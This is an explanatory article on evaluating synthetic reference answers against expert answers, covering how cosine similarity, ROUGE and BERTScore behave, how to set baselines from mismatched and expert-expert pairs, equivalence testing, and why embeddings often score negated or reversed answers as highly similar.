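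*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that long texts bunch together because they cover several subjects, which pooling blends into one vector, so length itself may not be the cause. To separate the effect of length from that of mixed subjects, the study lengthened texts by repeating one sentence, by joining neighbouring sentences and by joining random ones. Under either explanation, an average similarity of 0.90 for 200-word answers may be weaker evidence that synthetic references match expert ones than 0.90 for one-line answers.

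Cosine similarity also depends on where in the text the differences occur. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or deleted parts of them. Changes at the start lowered the cosine with the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. Two answers that both open by restating the question may therefore score high even if their conclusions differ.

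Text beyond an encoder's input limit doesn't affect the cosine. E5-large cuts its input at 512 tokens, according to SambaNova's *E5 Large V2*, and an older encoder cuts it at 128, or roughly 100 English words, according to PromptLayer's *stsb-roberta-large*. The older encoder would give two 300-word answers a cosine of 1 if their first 100 words were the same, even if the rest differed. The BERTScore software truncates texts at 510 tokens with its default model.

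Some encoders also require a label in front of the text. According to the E5 model card, users should put "query: " before both texts when measuring similarity, and performance drops without it. A newer related model, described in Hugging Face's *e5 mistral 7b instruct*, uses a one-sentence description of the task instead, so the same answer can have different embeddings under different instructions. Anyone who reports a cosine should name the encoder and its version, the pooling method, any prefix or instruction, and the token limit.

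### The Reddit study

Most of these problems apply to *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, which reported cosines above 0.99 alongside very little shared wording. To build its dataset, RECOM, the researchers collected 132,728 posts from September 2025 on the Reddit forum AskReddit, kept the 25,000 with the most replies and sampled 15,000 of those. Four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. After the researchers removed questions that models had declined to answer, 11,515 remained.

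The answers' average cosine similarity to the references was between 0.991 and 0.995, depending on the model. BLEU-1, which counts shared single words and penalizes answers shorter than the reference, was between 0.6% and 7.6%. ROUGE-1 was between 0.09 and 0.20. The paper calls this a "semantic-lexical paradox" and concludes that the models preserve meaning through extensive paraphrasing.

The cosines come from mean-pooled RoBERTa-large embeddings, and the model was not trained for similarity. The paper reports no cosines for unrelated pairs, such as an answer and the reference for a different question, so readers can't tell how unusual 0.99 is. The nearest figures are for the smaller RoBERTa-base, for which Jiang and colleagues and Parupudi both found average cosines of about 0.95 between random sentences. The larger model's baseline may differ, but a cosine of 0.99 from this kind of encoder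 is weak evidence of shared meaning.

The lowest scores also suggest that a high cosine doesn't guarantee that two answers mean the same thing. For three of the four models, the lowest cosine among each model's 11,515 answers was about 0.98. (The fourth had a minimum of 0, perhaps from an empty answer.) Three small models are unlikely to have given some 34,500 answers to open-ended questions without once straying from the reference's meaning.

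In the paper's own examples, cosine similarity was nearly the same whether or not an answer made the same points as its reference. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, a model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference lists other mysteries, including the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass and the Bermuda Triangle, but not Earhart. The similarity was still 0.9952. A second model's relationship advice, which repeated several themes from its reference, scored 0.9953. Even a list of office words ("Hello, thanks, please") scored 0.98 against a sentence describing the kinds of replies people had posted.

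The BERTScores, also computed with RoBERTa-large, fit this interpretation, averaging 0.833 to 0.848. The paper does not report whether the scores were rescaled. If they are raw scores from the default settings, rescaling them with the baseline of 0.83 would give about 0.01 to 0.10.

The researchers also ran a classifier that labels a pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the two). It labeled 86% to 90% of the pairs neutral and only 3% to 9% entailment. Many of the references report what a range of people said, so a direct answer to the question would seldom follow from one, even if it agreed with most of the replies. The high neutral rate therefore does not prove that the answers had different content, but it does not support the claim that they preserved the references' meaning either. The researchers acknowledge that two texts can be close in the embedding space without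 either following from the other.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models under test, wrote the references by summarizing users' comments, and one of the researchers checked a tenth of them. The study's cosine scores therefore compare model-written answers with model-written summaries, never directly with text written by people.

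## What do unrelated answers and pairs of experts score?

Suppose synthetic references have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the expert ones. If answers to different questions average 0.80 with the same encoder, and two experts' answers to the same question average 0.95, then 0.85 is a poor result, only a third of the way from the unrelated average to the expert average. If those averages are 0.30 and 0.86 instead, 0.85 is about what a second expert's answers would score.

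The builder of the test therefore also needs the mismatched-pair score, which is the average score between answers to different questions, and the expert-expert score, which is the average score between two experts' answers to the same question.

### Shuffling the pairs

The mismatched-pair score takes almost no extra work, because it uses answers the builder already has. A program pairs each synthetic reference with the experts' answers to all the other questions and averages the scores. A sample of 100 questions gives 100 × 99, or 9,900, mismatched pairs. The encoder, settings and texts are the same as for the matched pairs, so if the encoder compresses cosine scores into a narrow, high range, this score rises along with the matched-pair score.

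*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) compares a model's reasoning with an expert's on the Naranjo questions, which help doctors judge whether a drug caused a side effect. In a small check of whether their encoder needed correcting, the researchers also compared reasoning about unrelated questions, such as the second and the tenth. The cosine was about 0.30 to 0.40, and they decided that no correction was needed. This range also provides a lower reference point, since a cosine of 0.40 between the model's and the expert's reasoning on the same question would be no evidence that they agreed.

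Unrelated answers set a low baseline, though. Almost any answer about storing rice, right or wrong, will be closer to the expert's answer on storing rice than to an answer about mending a bicycle. Answers to different questions on the same topic, such as how long cooked rice keeps and how to reheat it, give a stricter baseline. If the synthetic references score barely above that, their similarity to the expert ones may come mostly from the topic.

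Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the choice of lower reference point can change the conclusion. They re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which took cosines above 0.8 as a sign that language models were converging on the same responses. Responses to different prompts had a median cosine of only about 0.11, so 0.8 looked very high. Schaeffer and colleagues then paired responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median cosine of 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

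With that encoder, answering the same prompt was enough to raise similarity most of the way from 0.11 to 0.8. The prompts were open-ended and models wrote all the responses, so the figures could be quite different for experts answering factual questions.

### Asking a second expert

The expert-expert score takes more work to get because two experts must answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The program then scores each pair, and the average shows how similar two competent answers usually are. It can be well below 1 because experts choose different words and details.

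With many human answers per question, researchers can compare groups of answers instead. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared how people and models completed 846 analogies. The researchers randomly split the human answers to each analogy into two halves, averaged the embeddings in each half and compared the averages, repeating this 1,000 times. No model's answers were as close to the human ones as the two halves were to each other. Yet many of the answers that only models gave were rated better than the human answers, so a score below the human level does not prove lower quality.

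Some researchers call a score high without measuring either reference point. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) compared responses from 25 models and found average ROUGE-1 scores of 0.19 to 0.37, depending on the model. They considered this high and concluded that models write more predictably than people. But they scored no human responses, and they note that, to their knowledge, nobody had rigorously measured at scale how similar people's responses to such prompts are. They relied on older work that found little overlap between people's summaries. They also scored no mismatched pairs, so readers can't tell how high unrelated English texts of that length would score.

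The experts must also write their answers without a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses by crowdsourcing, but suspected that models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline. An expert who drafts answers with a language model could raise the similarity between the expert and synthetic references without making either set more accurate.

### Placing a score between the two points

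With both reference points, the builder can express the synthetic score as a position in the range between them:

position = (synthetic score − mismatched-pair score) ÷ (expert-expert score − mismatched-pair score)

In an invented example, mismatched pairs score 0.62, pairs of experts score 0.78 and synthetic references score 0.75. The synthetic score is 0.13 above the mismatched score and the expert score is 0.16 above it, so the synthetic references are 0.13/0.16, or 81%, of the way up the range. BERTScore's rescaling has the same form but uses 1 as the top of the range. That would give 0.13/0.38, or 34%, and would count ordinary variation between experts against the model.

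The 81% is only as reliable as the two reference points. If answers to different questions on the same topic average 0.72, using that stricter lower point reduces the percentage to 0.03/0.06, or 50%. The range is also narrow enough for small errors to matter. An expert-expert score of 0.76 would have given 93%, and one of 0.80 would have given 72%. An error that large could easily occur with two experts and a few dozen questions, so a report should give the three raw scores as well as the percentage.

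Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used an equivalent formula to study how much 18 models resemble each other. Their upper point was the similarity between one model's repeated responses to the same prompt, and their lower point came from random pairs across all prompts and models. Converted from distances to similarities, their averages were:

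| Score | Random pairs | Different models, same prompt | Same model, same prompt | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 91% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 51% |

The builder also needs reference points for ROUGE-L, because a score of 0.18 is hard to interpret without knowing that even a model's second attempt at the same prompt reached only 0.26. If two experts' answers share equally few words, a low ROUGE-L score doesn't mean the synthetic references are worded unusually. The 91% for cosine needs more caution, because its lower reference point, random pairs from different prompts, is easy to beat. Qiu and colleagues treat these positions as a relative ranking of their measures and report the raw distances beside them.

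A position of 100% would mean that the synthetic references are, on average, as close to the experts' answers as the experts' answers are to each other. It would not prove that the synthetic and expert references are semantically equivalent, because experts sometimes disagree. If one says that cooked rice keeps for one day and another says three, that pair still counts towards the expert-expert score. Equal scores can also have different causes. A second expert's answer might score 0.05 lower because it leaves out a harmless detail, while the model's answer scores 0.05 lower because it gets the time limit wrong.

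### Trivial answers on Reddit questions

Reference points sometimes reveal that a score can hardly tell good answers from useless ones. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found this for ROUGE-L on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They tried two methods that make no attempt to answer. One copied the question five times, and the other returned a random answer to some other question. They compared the scores with those of real systems and of human answers:

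| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a system that looks up documents before answering | 0.161 |
| Random answer to another question | 0.162 |
| BART + DPR, another system that looks up documents | 0.185 |
| The question, copied five times | 0.200 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 0.212 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 0.244 |

A random answer scored as well as RAG, and copying the question beat both older systems. Human answers scored only 0.05 higher than random ones. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 0.082 higher than random answers, or 164% of that gap, which would make it far better than a person. But volunteers who saw its answers beside the longest human ones, in random order, preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and the rest were ties. For one question about shielding electronics, a random answer about internet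 "fast lanes" scored 0.194 and a human answer scored 0.186.

The human score is probably somewhat too low to serve as the upper reference point. Reddit users can read earlier answers before writing their own, and may deliberately add something different. Neither they nor the volunteers were necessarily experts, and the volunteers were often unfamiliar with the topics. Length also matters, since longer outputs scored higher on this collection. Still, a builder who finds such a small gap between unrelated and human answers should stop using the score for those questions, because a position within that gap would mean very little.

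### Doctors and GPT-4o on wound care

Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues had several qualified people answer each question. Their collection, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, contains medical questions in English and Chinese, with answers from experts and models and 16,041 expert judgments of the models' answers. In the wound-care part, patients describe a wound and attach photographs. Each of the 93 test questions has answers from three doctors. The researchers scored one doctor's answer against the other two, and then scored GPT-4o's answer against all three:

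| Measure | English: doctor | English: GPT-4o | Chinese: doctor | Chinese: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 | 0.660 | 0.783 |
| Human experts | 97.5% | 86.3% | 97.5% | 66.1% |

GPT-4o scored higher than the doctors on every automatic measure in both languages, so its position would be above 100% for any mismatched-pair score lower than the doctors' own. But the human experts accepted 97.5% of their colleagues' answers, compared with 86.3% of GPT-4o's in English and 66.1% in Chinese. The automatic scores and human ratings disagreed most in Chinese, where GPT-4o's ROUGE-L was more than twice the doctors'.

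Part of GPT-4o's lead may come from its third reference. Suppose an answer would score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 against three references, and the program keeps the best score. With all three references, the answer gets 0.50. With only two, it gets 0.40, 0.50 or 0.50, depending on which one is missing, for an average of 0.47, which is 0.03 lower. If the program averages over the references instead, the expected score is 0.40 either way. The paper doesn't state which rule it used for ROUGE. An advantage of 0.03 could explain GPT-4o's English lead of 0.015, but could hardly explain its Chinese lead of 0.27. Scoring GPT-4o against each possible pair of doctors and averaging the three results would have made the comparison fair.

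The human figures may not be quite comparable either. The doctors' 97.5% is the share of colleagues' answers that an annotator judged acceptable. GPT-4o's figures are probably average ratings, though the paper doesn't explain how it calculated them. Two people rated the English answers and one rated the Chinese, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the figures match 160.5 out of 186 in English and 61.5 out of 93 in Chinese. If the experts would have accepted some of the answers they rated 0.5, the real gap in acceptance is smaller than the one in the table.

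Yim and colleagues also tested how well each measure correlates with expert ratings of model answers. On three English collections, ROUGE-L's correlation, averaged over three kinds of correlation, was 0.15 to 0.20. BERTScore, using the best-matching reference, reached 0.22 to 0.41, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) reached 0.34 to 0.43.

For the Chinese collections, the ratings measured whether an answer was factually consistent with the references. On wound care, the correlation with these ratings was about zero for ROUGE-L, 0.12 for BERTScore and 0.31 to 0.39 for the three judges. BERTScore did at least as well as the judges on the other two Chinese collections, perhaps because the answers there were shorter. None of these correlations is high, but the judges are older models and newer ones may do better.

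### Why another model is no substitute for a second expert

A second model is a poor substitute for a second expert when setting the upper reference point, because models tend to resemble each other more than they resemble people. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, four chatbots and a person answered questions about a published simulation. The average cosine similarity was 0.586 between two chatbots and 0.497 between a chatbot and the person. Eight runs of one chatbot, DeepSeek, averaged 0.664 with each other.

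The first two averages cover different sets of questions, because the person answered only 39 of the 44. The chatbots averaged 0.459 on the other five. Without those, their average rises to about 0.60, so the gap is slightly larger on the shared questions.

Only one person answered, so the study can't show whether 0.497 is low for a comparison of two people's answers. The lower score also doesn't mean that the chatbots were wrong. When asked about the simulation's purpose, the person wrote "Prediction" and DeepSeek wrote that it was explanation and description, and the researchers judged DeepSeek to be correct. The study is only a small illustration, with one source paper and one human report, but larger studies support the same conclusion.

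In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were, partly because the models' responses shared more words. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), the average cosine among answers to an open survey question was 0.535 for models and 0.347 for people. The models' answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, and mentioned a median of four themes against one. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) found that models' replies were consistently unlike human ones. Cosines were 0.751 to 0.780 between replies from the same model and 0.443 to 0.595 between replies from different models.

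Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence of how closely two experts would agree. If two models average 0.90 on the builder's questions and two experts would average 0.78, the model-based upper point would make good synthetic references look poor. Using it would also favor references that sound like another model's.

### Testing for equivalence

With two experts' answers, the builder can test whether the synthetic score of 0.75 differs from the expert-expert score of 0.78. Finding no statistically significant difference would not show that the two are the same, because a test on only ten questions would often miss a real gap. If the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. The data would then be consistent with no gap, but also with a gap more than half as large as the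 one between the unrelated-answer and expert-expert scores. Fewer questions make a non-significant result more likely, so a builder who took that result as a pass would be more likely to pass with less evidence.

For an equivalence test, the builder first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The test starts from the opposite assumption, that the real gap is at least that large in one direction or the other, and looks for evidence against it. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the gap is not too far above zero and not too far below it. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely inside the margin.

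With a margin of 0.05, the ten questions fail because their 90% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. If 400 questions gave the same average gap and variation, the interval would be 0.022 to 0.038 and the scores would pass. The difference would also be highly significant in an ordinary test on those 400 questions. Both results can hold because a gap can be real and still be smaller than the margin.

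The builder has to set the margin before seeing the scores, because anyone who already knows that the gap is 0.03 can choose a margin of 0.05 and pass. In the invented case, 0.05 is nearly a third of the range from 0.62 to 0.78, which few readers would call negligible. A report should therefore state the margin as a share of the range.

Researchers have justified their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed three points on a 100-point quality scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reported results for five and seven points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tested whether a model could replace a human annotator, based its margin on how much human annotators differ from each other. A builder with three experts could similarly base the margin on how much the expert-expert score varies between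 pairs. However, if the experts disagree widely, the margin will be wide and therefore easier to pass.

An equivalence test also fails a model that is better than the humans. In simulations, *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a test for LLM judges, replaced a non-inferiority rule, which requires only that the model not be worse by more than the margin, with an equivalence rule. The pass rate for models better than the humans fell from 98.4% to 3.0%, and the equivalence test needed substantially more items. For quality ratings from a blind expert review, a non-inferiority test is usually the better choice, because it is not a problem if the synthetic references are better. For similarity scores, an equivalence test makes more sense, because a result above the expert level is not an improvement in itself, as the wound-care answers show.

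Passing either test on similarity scores shows only that the average scores are close, not that any given synthetic reference means the same as the expert's answer.

### What the average hides

An equivalence test compares averages, so it can also miss a few bad answers. In the invented case, if 95 of 100 synthetic references scored 0.78 and the other five, which didn't address the question, scored 0.62, the average would be 0.008 below the experts'. With a margin of 0.05 and enough questions, a set like this would pass even though one in twenty of its references was useless. The original average of 0.75 could come from 100 references that each fall slightly short of the experts, or from 81 that match them and 19 that don't address the question.

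In the chatbot study, scores varied widely between questions. DeepSeek's eight runs averaged 0.664 overall, but 0.921 on the one factual question, which asked for the publication reference, and 0.551 on questions that asked for an explanation. One question averaged 0.355. The researchers suggest using low consistency to decide which answers a person should check most carefully.

A builder can do the same with synthetic references by listing the score for every question and reading the lowest-scoring pairs first. The builder can also compare each synthetic score with the expert-expert score for the same question, because 0.60 may be normal when experts word their answers freely but a warning sign when they nearly always agree. Reading the lowest-scoring pairs will catch answers that don't address the question, but it will miss wrong answers that score as high as right ones.

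## Does high similarity mean that two answers say the same thing?

No, because two answers can score high by covering the same topic in much the same words, but they say the same thing only if every claim matches. A synthetic reference that agrees with the expert on nine points about storing rice but gives the time limit as a week instead of a day is still very similar to the expert's answer, though it doesn't say the same thing.

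Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it's the same whichever answer comes first. Entailment can run in only one direction, as when one answer leaves out part of the other, and cosine similarity can't show which answer says less. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, cosine similarity averaged above 0.99, but a classifier found entailment in fewer than one answer in ten.

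### People also rate contradictions as similar

Part of the problem comes from the human ratings that researchers use to test encoders. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, explain that the usual scale of 0 to 5 measures how much two sentences overlap in meaning, whereas entailment and paraphrase are yes-or-no classifications. Their example of a pair rated 2 is "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together". The sentences share some details, but the birds go in opposite directions.

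Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, asked ten people to rate how related the meanings were in each of about 10,000 sentence pairs, from 1 to 5, and to judge whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Of the 1,424 contradictions, 92% had an average relatedness of 3 or more, and 22% had 4 or more. For example, a sentence about boys playing outdoors while a man smiles nearby scored 3.6 when paired with a sentence that denies both. Among all pairs that scored at least 4, 27% were contradictions or pairs with neither relation.

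These figures probably overstate the problem for reference answers. Relatedness is looser than similarity ("night" and "day" are closely related), and the researchers created many of the contradictions on purpose by editing sentences. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) cites earlier work in which contradictions scored lower on average than paraphrases and entailments, though all three scored high.

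### Reversing an answer takes one word

People usually contradict an instruction by adding or changing a word or two, and restate it by replacing most of the words, so a contradiction can share far more words with the original than a paraphrase does. Jaccard overlap measures this by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. The altered copy of the expert's rice answer, with "week" for "day", shares 11 of 13 words with the original, an overlap of 0.85. The correct paraphrase shares 4 of 19, or 0.21.

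In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found an even larger gap in a set of short software and clinical instructions. Reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful restatements had only about 0.06. Any score that rises with shared wording will tend to rank the reversals above the restatements.

Embeddings handle synonyms better than word counts do, but they have more trouble with opposites. Words such as "raise" and "lower" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors tend to be close together.

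In a long text, a single changed word may also make little difference to the pooled vector. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about funding for grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the encoder SONAR. Negating one of the sentences gave a cosine of 0.98.

### Negated copies and true paraphrases

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several embedding models on 1.7 million biomedical articles. They compared the models' cosine similarity scores with experts' similarity ratings for 100 sentence pairs, and the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.819 with the ratings.

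The researchers then used some of the same sentences to write contradictory pairs by hand, 13 with a negation and 7 with an antonym. All six models they compared gave both kinds of contradiction a higher average cosine than the 11 pairs that experts had rated highly similar. Sent2vec's averages were 0.967 for negations, 0.983 for antonyms and 0.706 for the pairs rated highly similar.

The good result on the first test was possible because wording alone predicted the experts' ratings well. Simple Jaccard overlap correlated with those ratings at 0.751. The second test used so few pairs that the researchers didn't test for statistical significance, and the models are much older than today's encoders.

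Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested newer general-purpose encoders, including versions of E5, GTE and BGE. In one example, people rated the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1. Yet eight of nine encoders gave the headline a higher cosine with its negation than with the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. With gte-base, the cosines were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

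Cao then used a program to negate one sentence from every pair that people had rated at least 4 out of 5. Across eight encoders, the true paraphrase had a higher cosine than the negated copy in 77% of cases on average, and in 84% with the best encoder. Guessing would give 50%, so the embeddings do reflect negation to some extent. When people had rated the original pair between 3 and 4, the negated copy had the higher cosine slightly more than half the time.

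A harder test combined negations with opposites, as when "safe" has to match "not unsafe". The encoders had to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would give 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, and the best of three larger encoders built on language models reached 82%. Cao also gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from contradictions, which raised the eight encoders' average to 74% with only 200 training examples. Their embeddings evidently contained information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity reflected only weakly.

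Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, retrained an encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, to deal with the problem. They selected 50,000 sentences and had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of them. After they removed versions that differed too much from the original, about 31,000 of the sentences remained. Training then moved the negated versions away from the original and the hedged ones towards it. These are the cosines with "Global warming is real" before and after:

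| Compared sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, calling it "a hoax" | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt, on the ground that the evidence is too thin | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement, with "no doubt" added | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The encoder's average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54 out of 100, while its score on general similarity tests fell from 80 to 77. A builder could use such an encoder to compare references, but its training treats "I will probably go to school" as a close match for "I will go to school", so its cosine scores may not reflect differences in how certain two answers are.

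### Frias's two-by-two test

The negated sentences in these tests share nearly all their words with the original, and the paraphrases usually share fewer. A high cosine for a negation could therefore reflect its wording, and the tests can't show how well an encoder would do if negations and paraphrases were equally close to the original in wording. Frias designed a study to separate the effects of wording and meaning.

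The study crosses two factors: whether a text makes the same decision as the original or the opposite one, and whether it shares many words with the original or few. Applied to the expert's rice answer, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Keep cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one day" | "Leftover rice should be refrigerated and finished by the next day" |
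| Opposite decision | "Store cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one week" | "Leftover rice should be refrigerated and finished by the same day next week" |

Frias used two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses are distinct and one about whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Each task had ten original texts with four variants each, which gave ten pairs for each combination of task and variant, or 80 pairs in all. Frias computed each pair's cosine similarity with seven models, two of which ran with two settings each, giving nine encoder configurations.

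The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen same-decision pair has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen opposite-decision pair. If two same-decision pairs score 0.9 and 0.7 and two opposite-decision pairs score 0.8 and 0.6, the same-decision pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every opposite-decision pair scored above every same-decision pair.

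With word overlap held fixed, AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of 0.740 on the first task and 0.728 on the second. As a control, Frias checked how well the same cosines separated pairs with many shared words from pairs with few. AUROC was at least 0.975 for every configuration, partly because the two groups differed so much in overlap. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed less, AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

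Frias then repeated the analysis as a naive tester might, using only the reversals that shared many words and the restatements that shared few. Although the encoders and texts were the same as before, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases (nine configurations on two tasks), meaning that every reversal had a higher cosine than every faithful restatement. AUROC was at most 0.040 in the other five cases.

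Frias first claimed that the encoders had a basic fault, because reversals changed the embeddings less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. Frias dropped that claim after a review traced the pattern to word overlap. With overlap held fixed, reversals changed the embeddings more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases when both shared most of their words with the original. The two strongest, BGE and mxbai, both had AUROCs of about 0.90 on the first task. On the second, BGE had 0.79 and mxbai had 0.82. A builder who has to use cosine similarity can therefore gain a good deal by testing several encoders on pairs like these.

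The study is small, and most confidence intervals for a single encoder at one level of overlap include 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance. The near-total reversal in the naive test is much harder to attribute to chance. One language model generated all the pairs in the style of short software or clinical instructions, and one annotator labeled them. The AUROCs could be quite different for longer answers.

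A low ROUGE score makes it unlikely that an answer is a near-copy with one word reversed, because such a copy would score high. The answer could still make the opposite decision in different words, like the one at the bottom right of the table. Shared wording can't explain a high cosine for such an answer, but even with overlap held fixed, how well cosine separated same from opposite decisions depended heavily on the encoder.

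### Fixed thresholds

Many programs turn a cosine into a yes-or-no verdict by comparing it with a fixed threshold. LlamaIndex, a software library, includes a grader that by default accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, this grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder configuration. Its acceptance rate for right answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher.

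A different threshold would not have helped much. Frias tried five thresholds from existing software or vendors' advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of same-decision pairs accepted and the share of opposite pairs rejected. The median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and no combination of encoder, threshold and task scored above 0.700. The best threshold for pairs with many shared words differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best one for pairs with few, so no single threshold could be best for both.

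Using ROUGE and cosine together may not solve this. Frias tried a rule that combined cosine with Jaccard overlap, and it scored 0.750 on one set of texts but only 0.533 on another from a separate writing session. The faithful restatements in the second set varied much more in how many words they kept, so the relation between wording and meaning that the rule relied on no longer held.

Thresholds don't transfer between encoders either. In Tacheny's study, people rated 24.5% of the sentence pairs at least 4 out of 5 for similarity. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base and 84.5% with gte-base. Calibration reduces such differences, but Tacheny points out that a calibrated score estimates how similar people would find two texts. It does not give the probability that an answer is correct.

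Even a similarity threshold tuned on the right kind of text can misclassify many pairs. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) compared hypotheses that a model extracted from papers with ones that people had identified. The best threshold on hand-labeled pairs was 0.89, with an F1 of 0.72, a score that combines the share of accepted pairs that truly matched with the share of true matches accepted. In one mismatched pair, both hypotheses mentioned competing covert influences on participants, but the human version attributed them to the presence of an alternative option, while the model's version concerned reactions to political conspiracy statements. The pair's cosine similarity was 0.875, which is above a threshold of 0.8 but below 0.89.

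*From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) compared embedding similarity with an LLM judge's scores for 505 answers about chemical process development. The judge gave low scores to 77 answers, and 22 of those had a similarity above the median for their group of questions. The overall rank correlation between the two measures was 0.28.

### How far embeddings follow human judgments

Embeddings can still track human judgments of similarity quite well in some settings. Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*, studied feedback on student essays. Two annotators scored 120 pairs of comments from 0 to 4, where 4 meant nearly equivalent and 0 meant irrelevant or contradictory. These were the correlations (r) with the annotators' average score:

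| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU and chrF (overlap of words or characters) | below 0.1 |
| MiniLM, MPNet and BERTScore | below 0.3 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, best result | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.81 |

The best encoder did far better than the overlap scores and was not very far below the correlation between the two annotators (0.76). Both comments in a pair concerned the same paragraph, so a shared topic could not explain the result. A synthetic and an expert answer to one question also share a topic, so this test is more relevant than one that includes unrelated sentences.

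But 0.67 is a best case. To get it, the researchers had to put a phrase in front of each comment that described it as an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph. The result depended heavily on this added context, and a phrase that works on 120 pairs of comments may not work on other texts. Even at 0.67, the cosines account for only about 45% of the variation in the human scores, so a pair can still have a high cosine and a low human score.

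Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, found much weaker agreement. Experienced teachers read three comments on the same lesson transcript or student essay and picked the one whose ideas differed most. They made 640 such choices about mathematical reasoning and 458 about essay feedback. The researchers converted the cosines from 16 encoders into a probability for each choice and measured the distance from the teachers' choices, where 0 would be perfect agreement:

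| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each comment | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| 16 encoders | 0.650–0.653 | 0.481–0.490 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The encoders look no better than guessing on mathematics and only slightly better on essays, partly because of how cosines are converted to probabilities. For example, in a set of three comments, two might have a cosine of 0.90 with each other and 0.80 with the third. By cosine, the third is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.36, against 0.32 for each of the others. Even an encoder that ranked every set correctly could therefore score close to guessing.

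The researchers also tried two adjustments to the embeddings before computing the cosines. One improved all 16 encoders on the essays, and the best reached 0.415. The other made every encoder worse on both sets of comments. The embeddings therefore held some information about which essay feedback the teachers found different, but the study provides no evidence that they did for mathematical reasoning.

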